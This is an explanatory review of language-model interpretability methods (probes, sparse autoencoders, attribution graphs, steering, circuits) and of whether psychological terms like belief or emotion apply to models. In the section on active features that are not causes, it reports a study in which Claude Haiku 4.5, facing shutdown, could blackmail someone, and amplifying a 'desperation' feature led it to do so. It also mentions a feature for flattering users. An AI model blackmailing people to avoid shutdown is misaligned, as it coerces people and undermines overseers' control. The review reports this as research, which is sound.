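# Psychological structure inside language models: what interpretability research has found

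## How researchers read and change a model's internal activity

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network while it runs. Language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. A researcher with access to a language model can record every number it computes and overwrite any of them. But the numbers are unlabeled, and a large model produces millions of them for a single word. Most interpretability research tries to find out which patterns in these numbers represent something, and what those patterns do.

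Some findings are about narrow mechanisms, such as one that copies a repeated word. For others, researchers use psychological terms and write of concepts, beliefs, emotions or character traits inside a model. Both kinds of finding rely on the same few tools.

### From tokens to activations

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers, typically several thousand long, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions in the text. For example, at the word "it" in "the cat was hungry, so it", attention can bring over information about the cat. The MLP then works on each position separately, using thousands of small units called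 neurons, each of which computes one number. An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token.

Neither part overwrites the list it works on. Each reads the list and adds something to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this running sum as

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is what attention adds at layer i, m(i) is what the MLP adds, and r(i) is the total so far. The total is the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer the model converts the residual stream into a score for each token in its vocabulary, picks a likely one, appends it to the text and starts again.

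The model's weights determine what each layer adds, and training sets them in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable. The resulting network can continue all kinds of documents, from recipes to angry forum posts. Representing what people know and how they feel makes it easier to predict what they write, which is one reason to expect the network to contain structure that looks psychological. Post-training then uses example conversations and ratings of the model's answers, among other things, to make it respond as one character, the Assistant. Claude is Anthropic's version of this character. Post-training builds the Assistant from what the network learned in pretraining, and the same network can still write lines for other characters, such as a villain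 or a bored teenager.

### Properties as directions

An activation with 4,000 numbers is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space. In principle, just one of those numbers could represent a property such as "this text is in French". More often, researchers look for a direction, which is a weighted combination of all the numbers. The more strongly the property is present, the further the activation lies along that direction. The architecture gives some reason to expect directions. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream and reads the stream by taking weighted sums, which measure how far it extends along particular directions. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models store concepts as directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes this claim about the format of concepts from the question of what any single neuron responds to.

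The simplest way to find a direction is to collect texts with the property and comparable texts without it, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

direction = mean activation with the property − mean activation without it

As an example with invented numbers, suppose each activation has only two entries and the property of interest is whether a text is a complaint. Three complaints produce (5, 6), (3, 5) and (4, 7), with a mean of (4, 6). Three neutral texts produce (1, 2), (0, 1) and (2, 3), with a mean of (1, 2). Subtracting the neutral mean from the complaint mean gives (3, 4). This vector has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so dividing it by 5 gives a direction of length one, (0.6, 0.8).

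Projecting a new activation onto this direction means multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the products. For (4, 5), the score is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4. The average complaint scores 7.2 and the average neutral text scores 2.2, so the midpoint is 4.7. The new text counts as a complaint because its score is above that midpoint.

The method picks up every difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. If the complaints were also longer, the direction would partly measure length. Researchers therefore try to write pairs of texts that differ in only one respect.

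### Tools for reading

A direction that scores new activations in this way is a probe. Many probes are instead small classifiers that researchers fit to labelled activations rather than subtracting means, but they also take an activation and return a score for one property. A probe shows only that the activations correlate with the property. For example, it might recover the author's nationality from the activations on a recipe even though nothing later in the computation depends on that information.

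The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own final conversion step to the residual stream from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. This produces a ranked list of tokens, and researchers can repeat the step at each layer to see how a prediction develops. This method, too, only observes the model's activity, and it misses anything the output step cannot translate into a word. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) points to vectors that change a model's behaviour when researchers add them, yet do not decode into tokens. Researchers use a more recent related method, the J-lens, to look for concepts that a model is poised to put into words.

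Probes have the further drawback that the researcher must already know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder proposes candidates itself. It is a second network that converts an activation x into a much longer list f, most of whose entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from f. The first half of that, in the notation of Arora and colleagues, is

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

where W_enc is a table of learned weights, the two b terms are learned constants, and g traditionally sets negative values to zero. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and keeps the number of active entries low, so each activation becomes a sum of a few features out of many thousands. Researchers then read the passages on which a feature is most active and give it a label. The label records a correlation until someone intervenes on the feature.

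Sparse autoencoders can produce an overwhelming amount of output because they work on one token at a time. Even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). To reduce this, Anthropic tried averaging the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation first. In one test transcript, the Assistant wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The top token-by-token features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the top averaged feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. A judge model preferred the averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time, but they were less useful for picking a given turn out of ten (74%, against 95% for token-by-token features). Natural language autoencoders go further and turn an activation into a written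 description.

Features alone don't show how one leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes attribution graphs, which trace these connections for one prompt at a time. The researchers train a replacement for the model's MLPs, made of sparse features that each read the residual stream at one layer and write to that layer and later ones. They run the prompt, add correction terms so that the replacement's output matches the original exactly, and compute how much each active feature contributed to every later one. The result is a network of features connected by arrows, ending at the predicted token. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the features and loses a fifth of the behaviour explained.

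In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features led to "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "say Austin". But a graph describes the replacement model, and the original model may work differently. Without the correction terms, the largest replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The method also takes attention as given, so a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but can't explain why attention moved it.

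Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat graphs as hypotheses and test them on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is causal evidence that the model uses an intermediate step. The example is one of the successes, and the team reports gaining satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

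### Steering and ablation

The California swap is an example of steering, which means adding a direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. Researchers choose the direction and its strength, then observe how the model's behaviour changes. In the invented example, a neutral activation of (2, 1) scores 2.0 for complaint. Steering at strength 5 adds (3, 4), which gives (5, 5) and raises the score to 7.0. If the model then starts to complain, this shows that the direction can cause complaining.

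Ablation removes the direction to test whether the behaviour survives without it. The complaint (4, 5) scored 6.4, so the researcher subtracts 6.4 × (0.6, 0.8), or (3.84, 5.12). This leaves (0.16, −0.12), which scores zero. To ablate a whole neuron or feature, researchers usually set its value to zero or to its average over a dataset. The average is often safer because the rest of the network may rarely receive a zero from that neuron or feature.

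Steering and ablation both give causal evidence, but each can mislead. Strong steering pushes activations outside their normal range, where a direction may have effects it doesn't have in ordinary text. Ablation can leave behaviour unchanged even when the removed part normally contributes to it, because another mechanism compensates. A convincing study compares the effect with that of random directions of the same size and checks that the model is still coherent.

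Arora and colleagues used two ablation tests to judge a proposed circuit, a set of components that jointly produce a behaviour. The behaviour should survive when researchers average out everything outside the circuit, and disappear when they average out only the circuit. On subject-verb agreement ("The parents are"), a circuit of around 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B passed both tests almost perfectly. Sparse autoencoder features did no better, which weakens a common argument for using them.

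### Do networks need untangling?

That belief starts from the observation that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that may fire for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a layer with n dimensions represents many more than n features by giving them directions that are almost at right angles.

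A network could store three features in two dimensions by placing their directions 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, at strength 1, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ignoring the negative values gives the correct reading. When the first two are both active at strength 1, each measures 0.5, half its true strength. The scheme therefore suits features that rarely occur together, in a network that can tolerate some interference. Thousands of dimensions leave room for many more directions, with much less interference between them. If networks do store concepts this way, each neuron contributes to many directions, and researchers need a tool such as a sparse autoencoder to separate the concepts before studying them.

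Toy networks use superposition, but according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it is still only a hypothesis that superposition explains polysemantic neurons in large language models. Sparse autoencoders and other dictionary methods can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so their success doesn't confirm the hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. In a two-neuron layer, two features at right angles to each other will each involve both neurons if their directions run diagonally. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained model.

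In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that the field misread its founding evidence, some of which he helped produce. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found an image model that seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons, as if for later layers to recover. He now reports that nothing later in the model reads that combination. In language models, he attributes most apparent mixing to growth by association. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He concedes that the figures depend on what one counts as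 a single thing and how far one follows weak activations.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report firmer numbers in a follow-up paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that routes each token through a few of many sub-networks called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge could tell text that activates it from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly lenient, since random text will seldom fit the description. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

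A model can have few active neurons and still have many neurons to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply covering 23 open models, held the permitted rise in error at the same 2.9%. As models in the Gemma 3 family grew, the share of neurons they had to keep fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how top models work, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called Cammarata's work interesting but not a significant update, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

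The case for studying individual neurons is stronger when researchers look at what a neuron writes into the residual stream as well as what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that responds to two unrelated subjects, the Gospel writer John and a program for cracking passwords called John the Ripper. It adds "John" in both cases, which makes sense of a neuron that looks incoherent from its inputs alone. In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

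Cammarata seems to be right that researchers dismissed neurons too early. It is less clear how much that reduces the need for other tools, because superposition might occur in one part of a network but not in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but doubts it occurs among the neurons, where interference would create too much noise. Researchers studying emotions, traits and beliefs in models work largely with directions in the residual stream. Legible neurons would give them a second way to check their results, without making the directions any less real.

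## What separates a psychological finding from a narrow circuit

Researchers can explain a few behaviours of language models using only tokens, positions and lengths. Three of these explanations are unusually detailed, and they serve as a standard of comparison for findings that researchers describe with words like "belief" or "want".

All three rely on attention heads, several of which run in parallel in each attention layer. Each head computes how much to draw on every earlier position in the text and what to copy from there to the current position.

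### Circuits that copy, select and count

Suppose a text mentions "Harriet Quill" and later "Harriet" again. A model tends to continue with "Quill", even if the name never appeared in its training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains this with a pair of attention heads. A head in an early layer adds information about the previous token to each token's activation, so the activation at "Quill" records that "Harriet" came before it. When "Harriet" appears again, a head in a later layer, called the induction head, uses this record to attend to "Quill" and raise its score as the next token.

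The rule works for any tokens. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where meaning can't help with prediction. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that with all induction heads switched off, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial token sequences at chance level, and a model of 3 billion did much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived how the mechanism forms in a simplified transformer, where the required training time grows with the square of the input length.

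Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied a harder task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should rate "Mary" as more likely than "John", and it rates the right name higher in 99.3% of sentences of this type. A simple algorithm could do this by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. The researchers identified 26 heads that carry out these steps. Some detect that "John" has occurred before and pass on its position. Others use that signal to keep the last heads in the chain, which the researchers call name movers, from attending to "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

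The algorithm also suggests a way to make the model fail. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" makes both names occur twice, so repetition no longer shows which name is correct. GPT-2 small then rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors.

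The third circuit controls when the model starts a new line in text with a fixed line width. People can see how long a line is, but a model receives only tokens, which carry no visible length. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku does it. In one of the paper's prompts, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has reached 42. The next word would be "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model predicts a line break.

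The model decides whether to break a line in three stages. Attention heads in the first layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. The resulting count lies along a curve in a six-dimensional part of the residual stream, which keeps 150 values distinguishable without giving each its own dimension. Further heads rotate this curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. These heads attend strongly to the previous line break when the line is nearly full, and several of them with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the characters remaining. Near the end of the network, the space remaining and the length of the next word vary along almost perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranks a true line break above an ordinary token 91% of the time.

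Gurnee and colleagues tested the account by intervening. Removing the part of the residual stream that holds the count substantially harmed predictions only where a line break came next. Replacing the count with the average activation for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. Inserting "@@" could also disrupt the prediction, though most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. In files that record changes to code, "@@" marks a place where counting might sensibly restart, and some of the counting heads attended to it even in ordinary prose.

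None of the three accounts is complete. The 26 heads alone retain 87% of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name. Wang and colleagues searched for combinations of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and they found some with a very large gap, so the circuit leaves out something the model uses. The three-step algorithm should also fail when both names repeat, but the model usually still prefers the right name. According to *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), the model reuses the whole circuit on such sentences and adds ten connections. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the model settles on a line width from several uneven lines. Induction heads explain verbatim copying, but Olsson and colleagues also hypothesized that these heads account for most of what models learn from a prompt, and they had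 causal evidence for this only in small models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) identifies a distinct set of heads that also contribute to this learning.

But the missing parts look like more of the same machinery. Nothing in them suggests that GPT-2 small wants Mary to have the drink.

The line between a psychological finding and a narrow circuit is less sharp in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025). Alongside the heads that copy single tokens, the paper reports heads that copy whole words as units and help translate them. Removing the token-copying heads led models to paraphrase passages they would otherwise have repeated verbatim. A rule about tokens can't describe that, because a paraphrase shares the original's meaning and not its tokens, so the word "concept" starts to be useful here.

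### Do psychological terms add anything?

Gurnee and colleagues describe the line-break circuit as perception and the "@@" effect as a visual illusion. The analogy is suggestive, but dropping it would lose no predictions, because the count, the width and the comparison between them already explain what the model does. Deflationists take a similar view of every psychological description of a language model.

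Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine two deflationist strategies. The first is to point to brittleness: if a model solves a puzzle about what someone believes but fails when the wording changes slightly, it probably never had the ability. The second is to give a different causal explanation of the behaviour, often that the model just predicts the next token. Salvaggio (2026), in *What the ‘AI Torture Chamber’ Debate Got Wrong About the Research*, makes the deflationary case with an example. In 2024, Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Claude began to answer as if it were the bridge. Nobody concluded that Claude was a bridge, and Salvaggio sees no more reason to conclude that a model feels pain when researchers amplify a direction for pain.

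Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that the objection "it only predicts text" confuses what a model is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and people still track the truth about many things because doing so helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. A model might likewise represent which statements are true because this improves its predictions, though the argument doesn't establish that any given model does.

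This reply does not answer a further, deflationary argument. Even if a model has such representations, a full account of its computation would predict everything it does, so the word "belief" would be redundant. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that such an account may be possible in principle and would often predict better. But people might not be able to follow it, it would not give the system's reasons, and it would miss generalisations. For example, if a model treats it as true that a shop is closed on Mondays, one can predict that it will suggest going on Tuesday, object to a schedule with a Monday visit, and answer a question in French about the shop's opening hours, without tracing a separate circuit for each.

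This reply seems right, but it only works where the psychological description's predictions come true. The algorithm for induction heads is short, and the psychological term predicts nothing beyond it. Where the full algorithm is unknown or far too long to use, a psychological description is useful if it correctly predicts behaviour in situations that weren't used to find it. Grzankowski and colleagues take a similarly modest position. They would allow talk of beliefs and desires, which can be defined by what they do, but urge much more caution about consciousness.

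### Five tests for a psychological reading

Showing that a model represents something isn't enough to make a finding psychological, since even a thermostat has representations and a goal in the broad sense Chalmers allows. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has proposed that an activation represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the model uses that information, and if the activation could in principle get the property wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the last condition, arguing that it explains nothing extra. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku arguably meets all three conditions, with "@@" as a case where it gets the count wrong.

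Herrmann and Levinstein set four stricter requirements for beliefs, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. A belief-like representation should be accurate on questions we expect the model to know the answer to, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why it performs well. It should be coherent, so that a statement and its negation aren't both represented as true. It should be uniform, so that the same measurement works across subjects such as cities, numbers and job applicants. Finally, the model should use it to decide what to output.

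Accuracy has no obvious equivalent for an emotion or a character trait, and these standards don't address whose belief a representation would be. No single source has a list that covers every kind of psychological finding. The five tests below adapt Herrmann and Levinstein's standards and add points from Chalmers and from experimental practice:

1. Generality: does the same internal structure track the state across different wordings and settings?
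2. Specificity: does it respond to this state, or to something that usually comes with it?
3. Causal role: does it have the effects that the named state would have?
4. Ownership: does the state belong to the system or the character it plays, or does the text merely mention it?
5. Ordinary use: does the structure shape behaviour when nobody is steering the model?

A finding can fail to generalize after a small change in the test sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein retested probes that other researchers had trained to detect whether a model takes a sentence to be true. The training sentences contained no negations. The probes had been over 80% accurate on common facts, but when the test included negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would give. Accuracy stayed that low even after some training on other negated sentences, so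 the probes had not found a general representation of truth. But a single failure shouldn't settle whether a model has beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that people readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, and nobody infers that they have no beliefs about Noah.

Specificity is hard to establish because closely related concepts overlap in most data that is easy to collect. Researchers can only train a truth probe on settled facts, which are also widely believed and easy to look up. A probe that detects "most Westerners believe this" would score just as well on these facts. To tell the two apart, researchers need examples such as popular misconceptions, which are widely believed but false.

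The third test is based on functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a larger system. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes the philosopher David Lewis's version, in which one collects everyday truisms about beliefs and desires and then looks for states that make them true. One truism is that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. Herrmann and Levinstein apply this to a model that has to recommend something to take out in the rain. If a researcher pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends a newspaper, the representation is playing the role of a belief.

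Causal role also distinguishes states that are about the same thing. Chalmers notes that a model that believes an earthquake has happened and a model that aims to cause one both represent an earthquake, but the difference is crucial for safety. He makes a related point about a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model flatters the user. A model can flatter without having any concept of flattery, so the feature might stand for a concept, a habit or a goal, and we can't tell which from its label.

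Ownership is the test most specific to language models, because the text they process is full of other people's states. A model that continues a novel needs to represent the heroine's fear, but representing it doesn't make the model afraid. Even a state attached to the word "I" might belong to whoever is speaking, a doubt that Salvaggio raises about the direction for pain. The Assistant is also itself a character. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) considers two people who play characters in a game. An onlooker could predict the play by attributing mental states to one character, the Queen, but those states are in the mind of Roberta, who plays her, and the Queen doesn't need a mind of her own. People disagree about whether a language model has anything that corresponds to Roberta. Evidence about the Assistant's emotions or traits is therefore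 evidence about a character first, and extending it to the underlying network takes a further argument.

### Active features that are not causes

The fifth test is included because a direction that makes a model act desperate under steering may have no influence on its behaviour without steering. A feature can also be active exactly when it seems relevant and still contribute nothing to the answer.

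In May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner of Anthropic reported two features that were active when a model was asked the colour of grass. Both tended to be active in text about green and promoted green-related tokens, but inhibiting the first changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the second changed nothing. Their effects differed because they feed into different later features. The first was connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", and the second to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

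They then tested whether such connections help predict which features matter. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which in each group changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be the one that changed the answer. A score of 0 means Claude always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

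| What Opus 4.7 saw about each feature | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Texts that most activate it | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The texts that activate a feature, shown in the first row, were barely better than chance for identifying the cause on this test, even though features are usually named from them. Downstream connections helped, but not nearly enough to replace an intervention. The sample is small, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the work like remarks at a lab meeting.

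The same method is also relevant to whether a psychological state is the model's own. The team looked at several features related to desperation in a scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. Most were connected to features about discussing desperation, and amplifying them had no effect. One was connected to features about acting on desperation, and amplifying it led the model to blackmail. The label "desperation" would not have distinguished the two kinds. Because this result comes from steering, it shows that the feature can cause blackmail, but not that it drives the model's ordinary behavior.

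The separation between activations is also a poor guide to how well steering will work. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) built steering directions for 50 behaviours and measured the distance between activations for positive and negative examples. That distance explained 0.2% of the variation in how well steering worked. A state can therefore be easy to detect in a model's activations without offering much control over the model's behaviour.

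### Controls

Each test requires a comparison. For steering, random directions of the same length show how much of an effect comes from merely disturbing the activations. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) added stricter controls by also testing directions made from the same examples with shuffled labels, and directions that disrupted the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real directions did. On prompts not used to choose the settings, real directions shifted behaviour the intended way by an average of 0.124 on the study's scale, compared with 0.001 for random directions of equal length. The stricter controls also stayed near zero.

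One random direction isn't enough of a control, though. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the model OLMo towards or away from social events in its stories. At one steering strength, the random direction lowered the share of social events by 6.6 percentage points. The real direction still had a clear effect, with the share 23.7 points above the control when steering towards social events and 17.8 points below it when steering away, but a weaker effect could have been hard to distinguish from the random one.

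Matching the length doesn't keep activations within their normal range either. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside that range, though sometimes harmlessly. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) checked for this and found that the altered activations were between 0.91 and 1.10 times their original length, which is about how much activations at the same position vary between questions. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses a stricter control, scaling the steering vector to match the size of a change that the model's own activations undergo.

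Comparing a concept with its neighbours tests whether a finding is specific to that concept. A claim about fear should be tested against sadness, danger, bad news and neutral talk about fear, because a contrast with cheerful text would also pick out unpleasantness in general. The same comparison works for interventions, where a fear direction should have some effect that a sadness direction of equal strength doesn't.

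Probes need a different kind of baseline because the words of a text can themselves reveal much of what a probe is looking for. A passage about a funeral probably contains "grave" and "mourners", and a probe could detect sadness from those words even if the model had computed nothing about mood. Researchers therefore train the same probe on word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent each word before the model processes its context. They attribute to the model's computation only what its later activations add to this baseline. That gain can be modest, as when *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) estimated that on one grammatical task the early language model BERT held at most 12% more information than such embeddings.

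A related check replaces the trained model with one whose weights are random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons. The 2025 paper reports that a probe on a BERT model with random weights could still predict, to some extent, whether film reviews were positive. It argues that interpretability results should have to beat those from a randomised network, not just chance.

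Researchers use held-out data to test whether a finding generalizes, and the test is stronger when that data differs more from the original examples. Setting aside a random tenth of the examples tests very little if they all follow one template. The truth probes did well on new sentences similar to those they were trained on, but failed on negations. A convincing study holds out whole topics, phrasings or languages.

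These controls can't rule out every mistake, and compensation after an ablation is especially hard to rule out. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, the circuit's preference for the right name fell by only 5%. Other heads, most of which had contributed little before, took over the copying. The same could happen with a representation of an emotion or a goal, so an ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence against a psychological reading. Successful steering is also incomplete evidence that such a reading is right.

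## Concepts that hold across languages and contexts

A feature that responds to a single token can detect the word "small", but a feature that represents the concept of smallness should also be active for "petit" in French and "小" in Chinese, and later layers should use it in the same way in each language. Its activation should also depend on context, and it may be active even when no word for the concept appears in the text.

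In October 2025, Anthropic described a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active on prose about eyes in several languages, on the "@" signs that serve as eyes in a face typed with keyboard characters, and on the circles that serve as eyes in SVG, a code for drawing shapes. It activates on an "@" only when the lines before it suggest a face, and in SVG the circle for the head has to come first. When the researchers moved the eyes ahead of the rest of the drawing, the activation disappeared. A list of eye-related tokens couldn't explain this pattern. The concept has imprecise boundaries, though. In a drawing of a dog, a similar feature in a later model also responded to the ears and nose.

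In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Until then, it was unclear whether the method would work on a large commercial model. They found what is now the most famous concept feature, which responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and also to pictures of it, although they had trained the autoencoders only on text. Anthropic amplified this feature in the example Salvaggio uses.

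The label "Golden Gate Bridge" may make this feature seem more specific than it is. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the feature is active, and that naming features after their strongest examples creates false confidence. Templeton and colleagues had another model rate how well the label fit at different activation strengths, but they chose this feature and three others for the test because their meanings were straightforward. Researchers need to trace a circuit to see what the model does with a concept.

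### Opposites in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete the sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. The attribution graphs for the three prompts are very similar:

1. At the word for "small", early features represent its meaning as a size.
2. At the end of the prompt, middle-layer features represent the request for an opposite. In French, early layers first have to combine the several tokens that make up "contraire".
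3. The request and the size together activate features for saying "large", which are mostly the same in all three languages.
4. Meanwhile, other features track the language of the text, for example by responding to an opening quotation mark in French. They combine with the "large" features to produce "grand" rather than "large".

Steps 1 to 3 are largely shared across languages, and the language-specific parts are at the beginning and end of the network. If this account is right, it should be possible to change the operation, the word it applies to, or the language without affecting the other two, and the researchers tried changing each one.

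| What they replaced | With what | What the model then produced |
|---|---|---|
| The request for an opposite | A request for a synonym, taken from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| "Small" | "Hot", taken from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| The language | Another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

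The first two edits are the best evidence for shared concepts, because features taken from English worked in French and Chinese. But the synonym edit required unnaturally strong activations. The answer changed only when the features reached about four times their activation in the original synonym prompt, and the researchers set them to six times.

The original graphs also did not show how the model gets from "small" to "large". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) attributes this step to a limited set of attention heads. Where these heads attend depends partly on "opposite" features at the end of the prompt and on "adjective" features at the word they attend to. When the researchers inhibited the "opposite" features in the French prompt, the model began to offer words close in meaning to "petit", such as "faible".

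Even in this simple example, the languages share only part of the circuit. Lindsey and colleagues counted 27 features in its multilingual parts. Twenty were active in all three prompts, but only ten mattered enough to appear in all three pruned graphs. English also acts as a default, since the shared "large" features have stronger direct effects on English words than on their equivalents in other languages.

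To see whether the pattern holds beyond antonyms, the team translated paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese and measured

overlap = features active in both versions / features active in either version

If 60 features are active in both versions of a paragraph and 100 are active in at least one, the overlap is 0.6. Unrelated paragraphs provided the baseline. Features were highly language-specific in the first and last layers and much more often shared across languages in the middle layers. Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts.

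Anthropic returned to this measurement in September 2025 and found that the overlap increased with the length of the text. Stray activations accumulating in longer passages could have caused this, so the researchers compared the first and last sentences of paragraphs, since the last are no longer on average than the first. In translated paragraphs, the last sentences usually overlapped more than the first, while in unrelated paragraphs they overlapped less. Stray activations should not have produced either difference. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that the model builds up a fuller representation of the meaning as it reads.

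The evidence for shared machinery is weaker for grammar. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examined subject-verb agreement in 29 languages and five model families, and found that the circuits were only partly shared across languages. Models reused circuits most among languages that handle agreement in similar ways. An intervention developed in English may therefore not work in another language, even in a model with many multilingual features.

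### From Dallas to Austin

In the Dallas example, the concept is Texas, a word that isn't in the prompt. Haiku could have answered "Austin" without it, by memorising that "Dallas" and "capital" together go with "Austin". The graph contains direct connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, so some shortcut like this operates alongside the two-step route through Texas.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route by inhibiting one group of features at a time. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital", the model no longer named a capital. Identifying the state and preparing to name a capital are thus fairly independent steps.

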